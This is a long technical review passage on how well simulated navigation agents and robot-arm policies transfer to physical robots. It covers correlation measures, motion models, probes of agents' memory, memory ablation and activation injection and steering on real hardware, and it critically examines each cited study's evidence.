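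The researchers arranged cardboard boxes in a laboratory room in three ways and scanned each arrangement. They then ran nine PointNav agents in the scans and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. Each agent made 45 attempts in each setting, 810 in all. To compare the two sets of scores, they defined the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation across agents:

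SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

Here sᵢ is agent i's score in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages. The researchers first used the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, then searched for the settings with the highest SRCC:

| Settings of the test simulator | SRCC for success | SRCC for SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Competition settings, with sliding | 0.18 | 0.603 |
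| Best settings, without sliding | 0.844 | 0.875 |

With sliding on, all but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated episode, which left little variation in their scores to correlate with anything. Turning sliding off spread out the same agents' scores. Because the researchers picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents, the improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic for new agents.

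A high SRCC also doesn't mean that agents behave the same way in both settings. If three agents succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated episodes but only 50%, 40% and 30% of physical ones, the SRCC is a perfect 1.

Kadian and colleagues' robot results don't support their warning that agents that learn to slide fail badly on robots. The three agents trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. The comparison is confounded because the three also trained without motion noise and the six with it. The room also had few corners to exploit by sliding. In simulated Gibson buildings, which are more cluttered, turning sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for the three agents and 0.17 for the other six.

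Surprisingly, the search also found that the simulator predicted the LoCoBot's results best with motion noise set to zero. The noise model was based on earlier measurements of such robots, but the researchers suspect it didn't match conditions in their room. Adding a plausible imperfection to a simulator evidently makes it more realistic only if the imperfection matches the real conditions.

Recent simulators for robot arms have reached similar or higher correlations. Kim and colleagues report 0.96 for picking up objects, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 across three tasks. How closely the simulated tasks match the real ones seems to matter a great deal. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), the correlation was −0.475 for a general collection of simulated tasks and 0.895 for simulations built to mirror the real experiments.

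### How sliding changes what an agent sees

Sliding seems to concern only motion, but it can also change what a visual encoder learns. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained agents in Habitat to reach the spot where a photograph was taken. The agent has to compare the photograph with its current view to work out which way to go. One type of agent, with a small convolutional encoder, succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when both training and testing allowed sliding. Without sliding in the test, its success depended on how it had trained:

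| Training | Success without sliding |
|---|---|
| Without sliding | 31.7% |
| With sliding | 54.6% |
| With sliding, then more training without it | 65.7% |

Training with unrealistic sliding therefore prepared the agent better for realistic physics than training without sliding did. Monaci and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that can't slide keeps getting stuck early in training and rarely gets close to the goal, so its encoder has few chances to learn what the photographed place looks like from nearby.

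The researchers trained probes on the frozen encoders to estimate where the photograph was taken relative to the current view, and the results support this. The estimates were within 2 m and 20° for 41.6% of image pairs when the encoder had been trained with sliding, and for 31.9% when it had been trained without sliding. Removing sliding reduced navigation success much less for an agent whose encoder had learned to compare views before navigation training, from 90.5% to 81.7%.

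The two small encoders differed because their agents had moved differently and so had seen different things. The images and the architecture were identical, but a researcher who didn't know about the setting might have looked for the cause there.

### Three kinds of agent in two buildings

Sadek and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in their castle and office. One kind had trained only on scans of other buildings, another only on a scan of the building where it would be tested, and a third on both. The table gives success rates over eleven episodes in the castle and ten in the office:

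| Training | Castle, simulated | Castle, robot | Office, simulated | Office, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other buildings | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Test building | 100% | 72.7% | 70% | 80% |
| Both | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |

In the castle, the agent trained on other buildings failed three episodes in simulation and none on the robot. If the simulator and the robot were equally difficult, all three failures would occur in simulation by chance about one time in nine. In the office, all five failures occurred on the robot, which would happen by chance only about one time in sixty, so that drop is harder to attribute to chance.

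Sadek and colleagues also tested which kind of noise makes a simulator resemble the real castle, by adding noise to either the camera or the movements of the agent trained on the castle's scan. Most of the camera noise barely affected performance, while motion noise lowered it to about its level in the real castle or below. The physical robot also needed far more actions than the simulated one to cover the same route, partly because of the castle's thick carpets. Adding speckles to an image does not reproduce the differences between rendered and real surfaces, so this test covers only part of the appearance gap.

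### What the saliency maps showed

Sadek and colleagues drew saliency maps with Grad-CAM to see when the agent used its camera. The method calculates how strongly the chosen action's score would respond to small changes in the encoder's last convolutional layer, then overlays the result on the image as a heat map.

The researchers placed cardboard boxes between the robot and its goal. The map highlighted the boxes, and the overall influence of the image peaked when the boxes blocked the robot completely and the robot turned to get around them. In a control episode with the same boxes out of the way, the map mostly did not highlight them, apart from one step at which they might have become an obstacle. On an L-shaped route, the image had little influence along the first straight stretch and much more near the turn.

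This suggests that the agent responds to obstacles when they matter for its route, not just because they stand out. But there was only one control episode, and moving the boxes aside also changed the robot's actions and the boxes' size and position in the image. A saliency map could also miss large effects, as Wulff and Cangelosi's gradient-based estimates did in π0.5. Covering the boxes in the image and checking whether the robot drove into them would have been a stronger test.

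### Training with the robot's own motion

The best evidence that motion matters comes from Janny and colleagues. In most navigation simulators, the agent jumps instantly to its commanded position, but a real robot takes time to respond to a new speed command and may overshoot before it settles. The researchers added a simple mathematical model of this behavior to Habitat. They took its main constants, a response time and a damping factor, from recorded movements of their physical robot.

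The study compared three PointNav agents. One chose among four fixed steps, as in standard PointNav. The other two chose among 28 combinations of forward and turning speed, but only one trained with the motion model.

| Agent | Its own training conditions | Simulated test building, realistic motion | Real test building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed steps | 91.6% | 10% | 0% |
| 28 speeds, reached instantly | 98.3% | 25% | 10% |
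| 28 speeds, realistic motion | 97.6% | 100% | 92.5% |

The last two agents are the best comparison because they had the same commands. They did almost equally well under their own training conditions, but the one trained with instant motion failed in 18 of 20 physical episodes. The 92.5% figure is an average over four rounds of the 20 episodes.

The middle column of results is for a simulated copy of the test building, where the motion was realistic but the images and sensor readings still came from a simulator. The agents without the motion model already failed there most of the time, so a mismatch in motion was enough to produce most of the drop. Even the best agent's SPL fell from 82.1% in the simulated building to 61.1% in the real one.

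A robot's motion can also depend on software that the simulator leaves out. NAVER LABS Europe, where Janny and colleagues did this work, describes a safety program that slows its robot near obstacles. Agents trained without this program hesitated at doors and sometimes turned back, apparently because the robot wasn't doing what they had commanded. When the researchers added the program to the simulator, the hesitation largely went away.

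### Comparing errors in motion with errors in sensing

Janny and colleagues asked whether an agent relies more on its expectations about motion or on its sensors. They altered the robot's response time, damping or top speed, or added noise to its odometry, the position estimate it calculates from the turning of its wheels. The sizes of these changes can't be compared directly because they have no common unit.

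Their solution is a measure called distance to belief. They took 1,000 recorded sequences of commands, each five seconds long, and calculated where the robot would go under the original and the altered motion:

D = (1 / KT) · Σ ‖pₜ − p′ₜ‖

K is the number of sequences, T is the number of steps in each, and pₜ and p′ₜ are the positions at step t under the two kinds of motion, ignoring collisions. If slower brakes leave the robot an average of 25 cm from where the same commands would normally take it, D is 0.25 m. The researchers consider values up to 0.5 m realistic for the difference between a simulator and a real robot, and values above 1 m extreme.

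The researchers then let each agent navigate freely in simulation under the altered conditions and plotted its success rate against D. Both agents with 28 speeds were most sensitive to odometry errors. For the agent trained with realistic motion, changes in response time and damping were almost as harmful as those errors. The agent trained with instant motion did poorly under any realistic motion, so its results are weaker evidence of what it relied on.

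The comparison depends on the common scale, but the published formula covers only changes in how the body moves. Noise in odometry leaves the body's motion unchanged, so it isn't obvious what the equivalent distance is. The finding that both kinds of error matter is therefore safer than the finding that odometry error matters more.

### Prediction and correction

Janny and colleagues conclude that the agent tracks its position in two steps, much as a Kalman filter does. A Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating a quantity from an imperfect model and noisy measurements. It first predicts the new position from the last command, then corrects the prediction:

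estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

The gain K, here a number between 0 and 1, is high when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. If the model predicts that the robot has moved 30 cm, the wheel measurement is 40 cm, and K is 0.25, the estimate is 32.5 cm.

The sensitivity experiment doesn't show whether the agent makes predictions. Errors in motion and odometry hurt its performance, but they would do so whether or not it made predictions. For example, an agent that had only learned to brake a certain distance from a wall would hit the wall if its brakes were slower. The researchers also trained probes to predict the robot's future positions from its memory, which is more direct evidence of prediction.

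The most distinctive feature of a Kalman filter is that its gain, the weight it gives a new measurement, depends on how reliable the measurement is. An experimenter could test for this by making the odometry noisier for part of an episode and checking whether the agent relies more on its own commands. Janny and colleagues don't report such a test.

The researchers also trained another agent in a simulator whose motion varied from episode to episode, and gave it the current motion constants as an extra input. Under altered motion, its success rate was up to 31 percentage points higher than the original agent's. The gain may come from the varied training, the extra input, or both.

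### Visual features from a game of hiding objects

Features learned from crude rendered images can still be useful for real photographs. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) trained agents in AI2-THOR to play cache, a form of hide-and-seek in which one agent hides an object and another looks for it. They rendered the images at the simulator's "Very Low" quality setting.

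After training, the researchers froze the image encoder and trained new output layers on it for three tasks with real photographs. They compared this encoder with others trained on AI2-THOR images in different ways and with one trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

| Encoder's training | Type of scene, score | Depth, relative error | Walkable floor, overlap |
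|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | 19.6 | 0.311 | 0.523 |
| Navigation | 6.3 | 0.377 | 0.408 |
| Reconstructing images | 9.2 | 0.408 | 0.366 |
| Naming objects | 2.3 | 0.390 | 0.317 |
| ImageNet photographs | 41.1 | 0.270 | 0.605 |

Higher scores are better on every task except depth. The cache encoder did better than the others trained in AI2-THOR on every task. It came fairly close to the ImageNet encoder on depth and walkable floor, but its score for recognising types of scene was less than half as high. This makes sense, because poor rendering preserves the shape of a room better than the textures and variety of objects that distinguish a library from an office. The cache encoder had matched or beaten the ImageNet encoder on AI2-THOR's own images, so its relative performance did fall on real photographs.

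Weihs and colleagues found that the game's rewards alone couldn't train a good encoder, so they also trained it to predict the next image after an action and to identify the action that links two images. Much of the learning came from these two tasks, and the game supplied varied experience.

The agents' memory also contained information about hidden objects. A linear probe identified whether an object was inside or behind a container with 71.5% accuracy, against 63.4% for the best alternative. After an object had passed out of sight, a probe located it on its path with 64% accuracy, against 59.6%. These tests took place entirely in AI2-THOR. The tests on photographs covered only the image encoder, and no robot acted on its features.

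### Photorealism and realistic motion

The motion experiments may understate the importance of appearance, because Janny and colleagues' robot had range sensors as well as a colour camera. When the researchers replaced one input at a time with data from other scenes, the agent's success depended mostly on odometry and the range sensors and very little on the camera. Range readings are almost the same in a simulator and a real building, but rendered images are easy to tell from photographs. The agent may have transferred to the real world so well because it relied little on the input that differed most.

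NAVER LABS Europe tested this by changing the training so that the agent had to use its camera. The agent still navigated very well in simulation, but its performance on the robot dropped to zero, and it repeated the same behaviour indefinitely. Janny and colleagues report that altering the colours of the camera images during testing raised success on the real robot by about 15%, so the original agent can't have ignored the camera completely, although the laboratory says it did. An input that contributes little useful information can evidently still cause failures when it looks unfamiliar.

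More detailed physics isn't always better either. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained navigation agents for three different legged robots in Habitat and iGibson. Simple motion models built from real data worked better than more detailed simulation, because the detailed simulation ran too slowly for large-scale training and the agents overfitted to errors in its physics. This fits Janny and colleagues' results, since their motion model is also simple and based on measurements of the robot.

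The closest thing to a direct comparison of appearance and physics is a robot-arm study by Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*. They trained policies to push a T-shaped block using a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. For finer control, they also ran experiments with a second simulator in place of the real world. Removing the remaining difference in physics between the two simulators raised the success rate by 15.5%. Removing the difference in appearance raised it when the physics also matched, but slightly lowered it otherwise. Wei and colleagues suggest that the policy needs to distinguish the two environments when they require different movements. Giving it an explicit label for the environment restored the lost performance.

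A probe, linear or not, is likely to be able to distinguish simulated from real inputs in a policy trained on both. Wei and colleagues' probes of four such policies distinguished them perfectly from the encoded observations and with 74% to 93% accuracy from the final layer. The final layer might differ partly because a planning program produced the simulated demonstrations and a person produced the real ones, so the policy learned different styles of movement. Whatever the cause, hidden states recorded in simulation can differ systematically from those recorded on the robot, even in a policy that works well in both.

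Wei and colleagues caution that changes in colour and physics can't be measured in a common unit, so their results don't show which matters more in general. The case for realistic motion is strong for fast wheeled robots with range sensors. Appearance clearly matters too for agents that depend on a colour camera. However, none of these studies varied image quality and the realism of the motion independently and then tested the agents on a physical robot.

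## Testing internal representations on physical robots

Suppose a probe decodes nearby free space from a simulated agent's memory, and the agent gets stuck when researchers clear that memory. If they then move the same network to a physical robot, they can test three claims, each stronger than the one before it:

| Claim | What the researchers have to observe |
|---|---|
| The behaviour transfers | The robot completes the task |
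| The representation transfers | A probe trained only on simulated hidden states gives correct answers about the physical room |
| The mechanism transfers | An activation intervention has the same effect on the robot as in the simulator |

To test whether the representation transfers, the researchers have to use the probe trained in simulation without retraining it. A new probe trained on the robot's recordings might do just as well, but that would show only that the memory holds the information, perhaps in a different form than in simulation.

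A probe can remain accurate even when the hidden states change a great deal. If moving to the robot shifts the hidden state by δ, the estimate of a linear probe with weights w changes by w · δ. For example, if w = (1, 0), a shift of (0, 5) leaves the estimate unchanged, while a shift of (0.5, 0) changes it by 0.5. Wei and colleagues could distinguish simulated from real inputs in their policies' hidden states, but a probe for the block's position might still have worked on both.

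### Success with different hidden states

Janny and colleagues' navigation agent relied mostly on odometry and range sensors. A hypothetical probe trained in simulation could decode from the agent's memory whether the floor was wood or carpet, which only the camera shows. On the robot, the camera's images differ from the simulated ones, so the probe might fail completely. The robot would still reach its goal, because the range sensors detect the walls.

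NAVER LABS Europe's *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI* describes a camera-dependent version of this agent. Its success rate in simulation did not reveal that it depended on a different input from the original agent, and this became obvious only when it failed on the robot.

Neither success nor failure on a physical robot is strong evidence about an agent's hidden states. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) tested three methods of searching for objects in six homes, with 60 episodes for each method. A classical method succeeded in 78% of simulated episodes and 80% of real ones, and a modular method, which combines learned and classical parts, rose from 81% to 90%. An agent trained end to end fell from 77% to 23%. Its memory may have become meaningless on the robot, or it may have recorded the explored rooms correctly while the visual encoder failed to recognise the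 target object. Probes trained in the simulator to detect which rooms the agent has explored and whether the target is in view would help to locate the fault when applied to the robot's hidden states.

### Decoding free space from a robot's memory

Janny and colleagues came closest to this test, in a study with 262 episodes on a real robot. They trained a probing network on data from scanned buildings in HM3D to predict, from the agent's memory (its hidden state) alone, which parts of a 3 m square around it were occupied. They then applied the probe to the agent's hidden states in their own test building, first in a simulated copy and then as the robot drove through the real one.

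The probe still worked on the physical robot. The researchers combined its predictions from 14 real episodes into one map, which closely matched the building's floor plan, even around doors and transparent walls. Combining predictions improves the match, though, because the robot passes each wall many times and errors in single predictions tend to average out.

Accuracy on single predictions is harder to interpret on a robot because the correct answers are less certain. The researchers had a map of the building, but furniture had moved since it was made, and they had to align the predictions with the map using only the robot's own estimate of its position. They computed accuracy by "ignoring furniture changes and localization error", which could mean two things. If they made no correction, the reported score is probably too low, because correctly detecting a chair that isn't on the map counts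 as an error. If they left out the affected places, the score may be too high, because cluttered places are probably the hardest.

The probe's errors were largest in the range sensors' dead zone, the area around the robot that they don't cover. The robot would often have sensed that area a few steps earlier, so a memory that stored a map could fill it in. The poor predictions there suggest that much of the decoded free space comes from the latest sensor readings. Comparing this probe with one trained only on the current readings would show how much the memory adds.

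Range readings are also an easy case for transfer because they are similar in a simulator and a real building. The result is good evidence that this agent represents nearby obstacles in the same way in both settings, but it doesn't show that a probe for something the agent sees with its camera would also work in a real building. NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* describes the memory as holding "elements of emerging maps", which seems about right.

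### An estimate of future reward

The agent's critic is another readout of its hidden state that was trained in the simulator. PPO, the reinforcement learning method the researchers used, trains the critic alongside the output that chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the rest of the episode. It is needed only during training, but researchers can still record its estimates on the robot.

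Janny and colleagues did so in a demonstration in a crowded building. Two doors led towards the goal, and the robot chose one that people were blocking. The estimate fell as the robot went south to look for another way. The robot then tried to go north but could not get past some glass panels, and the estimate became negative. The estimate jumped as soon as the robot abandoned this route. The robot returned to the blocked door, then tried the other door and reached the goal, where the estimate settled at 2.5, the reward for a successful episode.

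The final value suggests that the critic still worked on the robot. The researchers also take the jump as some evidence that the agent represents its position in a plan made up of whole paths. A simpler explanation is that the robot had turned away from a glass wall to face open floor, which usually precedes progress in training. The researchers have only this single episode, interpreted after it happened, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They could test the two by placing the robot in the same spot, facing the same open floor, with and without a memory of the dead end.

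### Short-term prediction without long-term plans

If an agent has a plan, its future positions should be predictable from its hidden state. Janny and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each number of steps ahead, using only the current hidden state. Over 20 steps, or about six seconds, the average error was 0.77 m. This is fairly small given that the agent could travel up to 6 m in that time, but it would be useful to compare it with the error from assuming that the robot keeps its current speed and direction.

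Two other versions had lower errors. The error was 0.56 m when the researchers ran the agent's own recurrent update forward without new observations, and 0.44 m when they gave a probe the goal and one action as extra inputs. The agent takes that action just before the moment the probe has to predict, so the probe gets some information about the agent's future behavior. The 0.44 m is therefore weaker evidence than the 0.77 m about what the hidden state contains.

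Janny and colleagues argue that such predictions require a sense of how the robot moves and a plan for the next few seconds. They scored these probes on about 39,000 paths through simulated buildings, not on the robot, so the evidence for short-term plans comes from simulation. The study doesn't establish whether the same probes would work on the robot's hidden states.

Tests on the robot itself revealed planning failures over longer distances. The researchers compared the robot's decisions in 60 real episodes with those of an expert planning algorithm that had the building's floor plan. The two agreed near bottlenecks such as doors, but the robot failed to carry out its plans in narrow passages. On one route, where the walkable path was much longer than the straight line to the goal, the robot made poor decisions and failed every time.

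Each round of tests has 20 routes, so a route that always fails lowers the success rate by only five percentage points. A robot could succeed in 95% of episodes and still be unable to plan the one kind of route that requires first moving away from the goal. Janny and colleagues conclude that the memory holds limited planning information, useful over a short to medium range.

### Clearing the robot's memory

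To test whether the robot used its memory, Janny and colleagues ablated all of it, setting the whole hidden state to zero at regular intervals while the robot drove.

| When the researchers cleared the memory | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |
| Only within 2 m of the goal (their standard setting) | 100% | 63.3% |
| Every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
| Every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
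| Every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |

The more often the researchers cleared the robot's memory, the more often it failed. They think it got stuck because it could no longer remember which places it had explored. The SPL figures fit this explanation. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of successful episodes, which was 63% in the standard setting and about 75% with clearing every 3 seconds. Efficiency probably rose because the robot failed on the routes that required exploration and detours, which left the direct ones, rather than because its routes improved.

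The sample is small and its size is uncertain. Janny and colleagues report these results as coming from 14 episodes, but no number of successes out of 14 gives 75%, 80% or 85%. All three percentages are possible with 20 episodes. If the standard setting and the 3-second setting each had 20 episodes and clearing made no difference, the chance of all five failures falling in the 3-second setting would be about 1 in 42. If the standard setting had only 14 episodes, the chance would be about 1 in 18.

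The robot did worst when the researchers never cleared its memory. The agent receives the goal's coordinates relative to the point where the episode began, and with an old memory it tended to stop too early. Clearing the memory near the goal prevented this. The standard setting, which had 100% success, therefore already includes an intervention on the agent's memory.

Each time the researchers cleared the agent's memory, they also treated the robot's current position as a new starting point and recalculated the goal's coordinates from there, because the agent may use its memory to work out where the goal lies. The updated coordinates presumably help the robot, so the fall from 100% to 75% may understate how much losing its record of explored rooms matters. Recalculating the coordinates without clearing the memory would separate the two effects, if the agent could navigate despite the mismatch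 between its memory and the new coordinates.

Even so, the robot usually reached its destination with no memory older than 3 seconds, or about nine decisions. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents benefited from remembering events from hundreds of steps earlier. The comparison is rough because the buildings and tasks differ, but it fits their conjecture that agents rely less on memory when they can sense the obstacles around them.

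This ablation shows that memory affects the physical robot's behaviour. The researchers could test more strictly whether the mechanism transfers by clearing the memory on the same schedule in the simulated copy of the building and comparing the simulated and physical failures route by route.

### Injecting a recorded task on a UR10e

Grant and colleagues also tried activation injection on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They first retrained π0.5 for this arm on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, which people had performed by remote control. The recordings total about 67 minutes at 15 frames per second. The retrained policy succeeded in 160 of 210 trials (76.2%), with success rates from 66.7% to 86.7% across the tasks.

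The arm used a different network from those that ran in LIBERO, and the injected hidden states came from the arm's own episodes. The experiment can therefore show that the same kind of effect occurs in a network trained for a physical robot, but not that a mechanism in a particular network still works when that network is moved from simulator to robot.

The researchers used two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. They gave the arm the instruction for one task and injected hidden states recorded during the other task into the same two layers as in simulation. In one control they injected nothing, and in another they injected a random vector of the same magnitude.

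| | Told to move the toy, recording of stacking | Told to stack, recording of the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hidden states | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The table gives the number of trials in which the arm performed the recorded task. Grant and colleagues write in their abstract that both controls failed every time. In fact, one control trial in 23 succeeded, but this hardly affects the contrast.

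In the eight trials that did not follow the recording of the toy, the arm also reached for the toy first and changed course only after failing to grasp it. This is slightly odd, because commands that come entirely from a recording can't depend on whether the gripper caught anything. Perhaps the recording had already ended. After an injected sequence ended, the policy took control again and went through fragments of tasks from its training.

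The error from unmatched noise, also present in the simulated runs, was more obvious on the physical arm. The simulated measurements mostly hid it because they compared only the direction of the commands. The arm executes the raw command values, so the error weakened the effect and distorted the gripper's commands until the researchers reused the noise from the recorded episode.

### Moving the object away from its recorded place

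Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position and repeated the injection 50 times, 25 for each task. The arm went to the recorded position in every trial. If nothing was there, the gripper closed on air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order. A displacement of about a centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

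They take this as support for their claim that the movement is tied to coordinates in the workspace. But the objection to the simulated result applies here too. Playing the recorded commands back without any network should also send the arm to the old place 50 times out of 50, so the test provides little evidence about how the policy chooses where to go.

The same trials without injection are more informative. When the policy received the matching instruction and its own hidden states, it reached the object after it had been moved 10 to 15 cm, which is evidence that it located the object by sight rather than from memorised coordinates. This fits Zhang and colleagues' simulated tests, where π0.5 usually adjusted to short moves but not long ones. A physical test at 30 cm, without injection, would show whether the arm has the same limit.

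Another team did observe such a failure on physical robots. According to Grant and colleagues, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Lock-In* that the performance of a further-trained version of π0.5 collapsed when objects moved, and attributed this to drift in the visual encoder. Grant and colleagues instead place the fault later, in the layers that generate movement, citing their probes for the kind of instruction. But an encoder could stop representing the mug's position correctly while the instruction remains perfectly decodable, so the probes don't rule out Huang and colleagues' explanation.

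Grant and colleagues restored a missing goal in π0.5 by editing an early layer, but they ran these edits only in simulation. A better physical test of the mechanism would apply such an edit on the UR10e and then move the object. If the arm followed the object, the model would be using its cameras, whereas if the arm went to the object's old position, the model would be relying on memory.

### Steering arms on UR5 and DROID hardware

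Other teams have steered policies on physical arms without replaying whole episodes. Grant and colleagues summarise several such studies, including one by Häon and colleagues, who steered both OpenVLA and π0-FAST and used a UR5 arm for their hardware tests. The steering changed how fast the policies moved and how high they lifted.

Speed and height are convenient to study on hardware because a researcher can measure both from the arm's position record, without knowing where every object is. They also don't depend much on the scene. An edit that makes an arm lift higher should do so whether it holds a mug or a banana, so its success is weak evidence that more specific representations, such as an object's location, work the same way on a robot.

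Three studies from 2026 used DROID hardware, a standard robot-arm setup that several laboratories use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and changed which object it chose by adjusting single features. These edits had no instruction to override. Overriding an instruction for a different object would be stronger evidence that the policy normally uses the feature to choose.

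Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed both π0.5's grasp and its choice of object. Their method starts from linear probes and makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives a probe the desired output. For a single probe with weights w, a current output ŷ and a desired output y*, that change is

δ = w · (y* − ŷ) / |w|²

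For a linear probe with weights w = (3, 4), the smallest change to the activations that raises the probe's output from 2 to 7 is (0.6, 0.8), since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Making this edit tests whether the decoded fact has a causal effect on the robot's behavior. If the policy doesn't use that fact, the edit will change the probe's output without changing the arm's movement. Because the edit is as small as possible, it is less likely than a full injection to put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

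In the third study, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering*, Miao, Kim and colleagues shifted one layer's hidden states towards the patterns found in successful episodes, which raised the success rate on the instructed task. General disruption is a less likely explanation for an improvement than for a failure, because random disturbances rarely make a robot better at its task. But the improvement doesn't show what the policy was getting wrong.

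Grant and colleagues object that steering a single feature can't separate an object from its usual location, because the two always appear together in training. If the cup always stood on the left, steering a "cup" feature would have the same effect as steering a "left" feature. Moving the objects between trials would separate the two, as it did in the simulated test where an edit at the noun redirected a robot in 60 rearranged scenes. To show that a mechanism transfers, researchers would also need to find an edit using simulated episodes and apply it unchanged to the same network on a physical robot. It isn't clear whether anyone has done this with a robot arm.

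### Restarts, ground truth and the number of trials

A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state. Janny and colleagues' robot drove from one goal to the next, so each episode began where the previous one had ended, including any small accumulated errors in position and heading. They therefore used fixed sets of goals and compared success rates across a whole set rather than between single pairs of episodes. Grant and colleagues arranged matching scenes for the trials with and without injection. A centimetre's displacement could make a grasp fail, so they must have repositioned the blocks quite precisely to get 26 successes out of 26.

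Ground truth is also approximate. Janny and colleagues had to estimate the robot's position from its sensors. When they replaced the usual estimate, based on range readings, with one based on camera images, the agent's success rate fell from 100% to 42.9%, mainly because the robot stopped in the wrong place. Position errors can also distort a probe's score, because a correct prediction may be compared with the wrong part of the map.

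Grant and colleagues classified each trial as the recorded task, the instructed task or neither, so they didn't need exact positions. They also kept video of every trial. This classification is adequate when the choice is between a toy and a stack of blocks. However, the physical result of 26 of 26 and the simulated result of 99.6% measure different things, because the simulated result is based on comparing directions of movement. A simulated episode could count as following the recording without completing the recorded task.

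Robot time limits how many physical trials researchers can run. Testing the three methods in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* took 45 hours, at 15 minutes per episode. Grant and colleagues ran about 400 physical trials, about a thousandth of the number they ran in simulation, and 210 of these measured the policy's ordinary success rate. Success rates from small samples are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for 18 successes in 26 trials is 50% to 83.5%.

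Small differences between conditions therefore mean very little. When Janny and colleagues tested six delays between the robot's observations and its decisions, four gave 100% success and two gave 92.9%, or one failure each in 14 episodes. More trials would narrow such ranges. But Grant and colleagues' injections used only one policy and one pair of tasks, so repeating them couldn't show whether the results would hold for other policies or task pairs.
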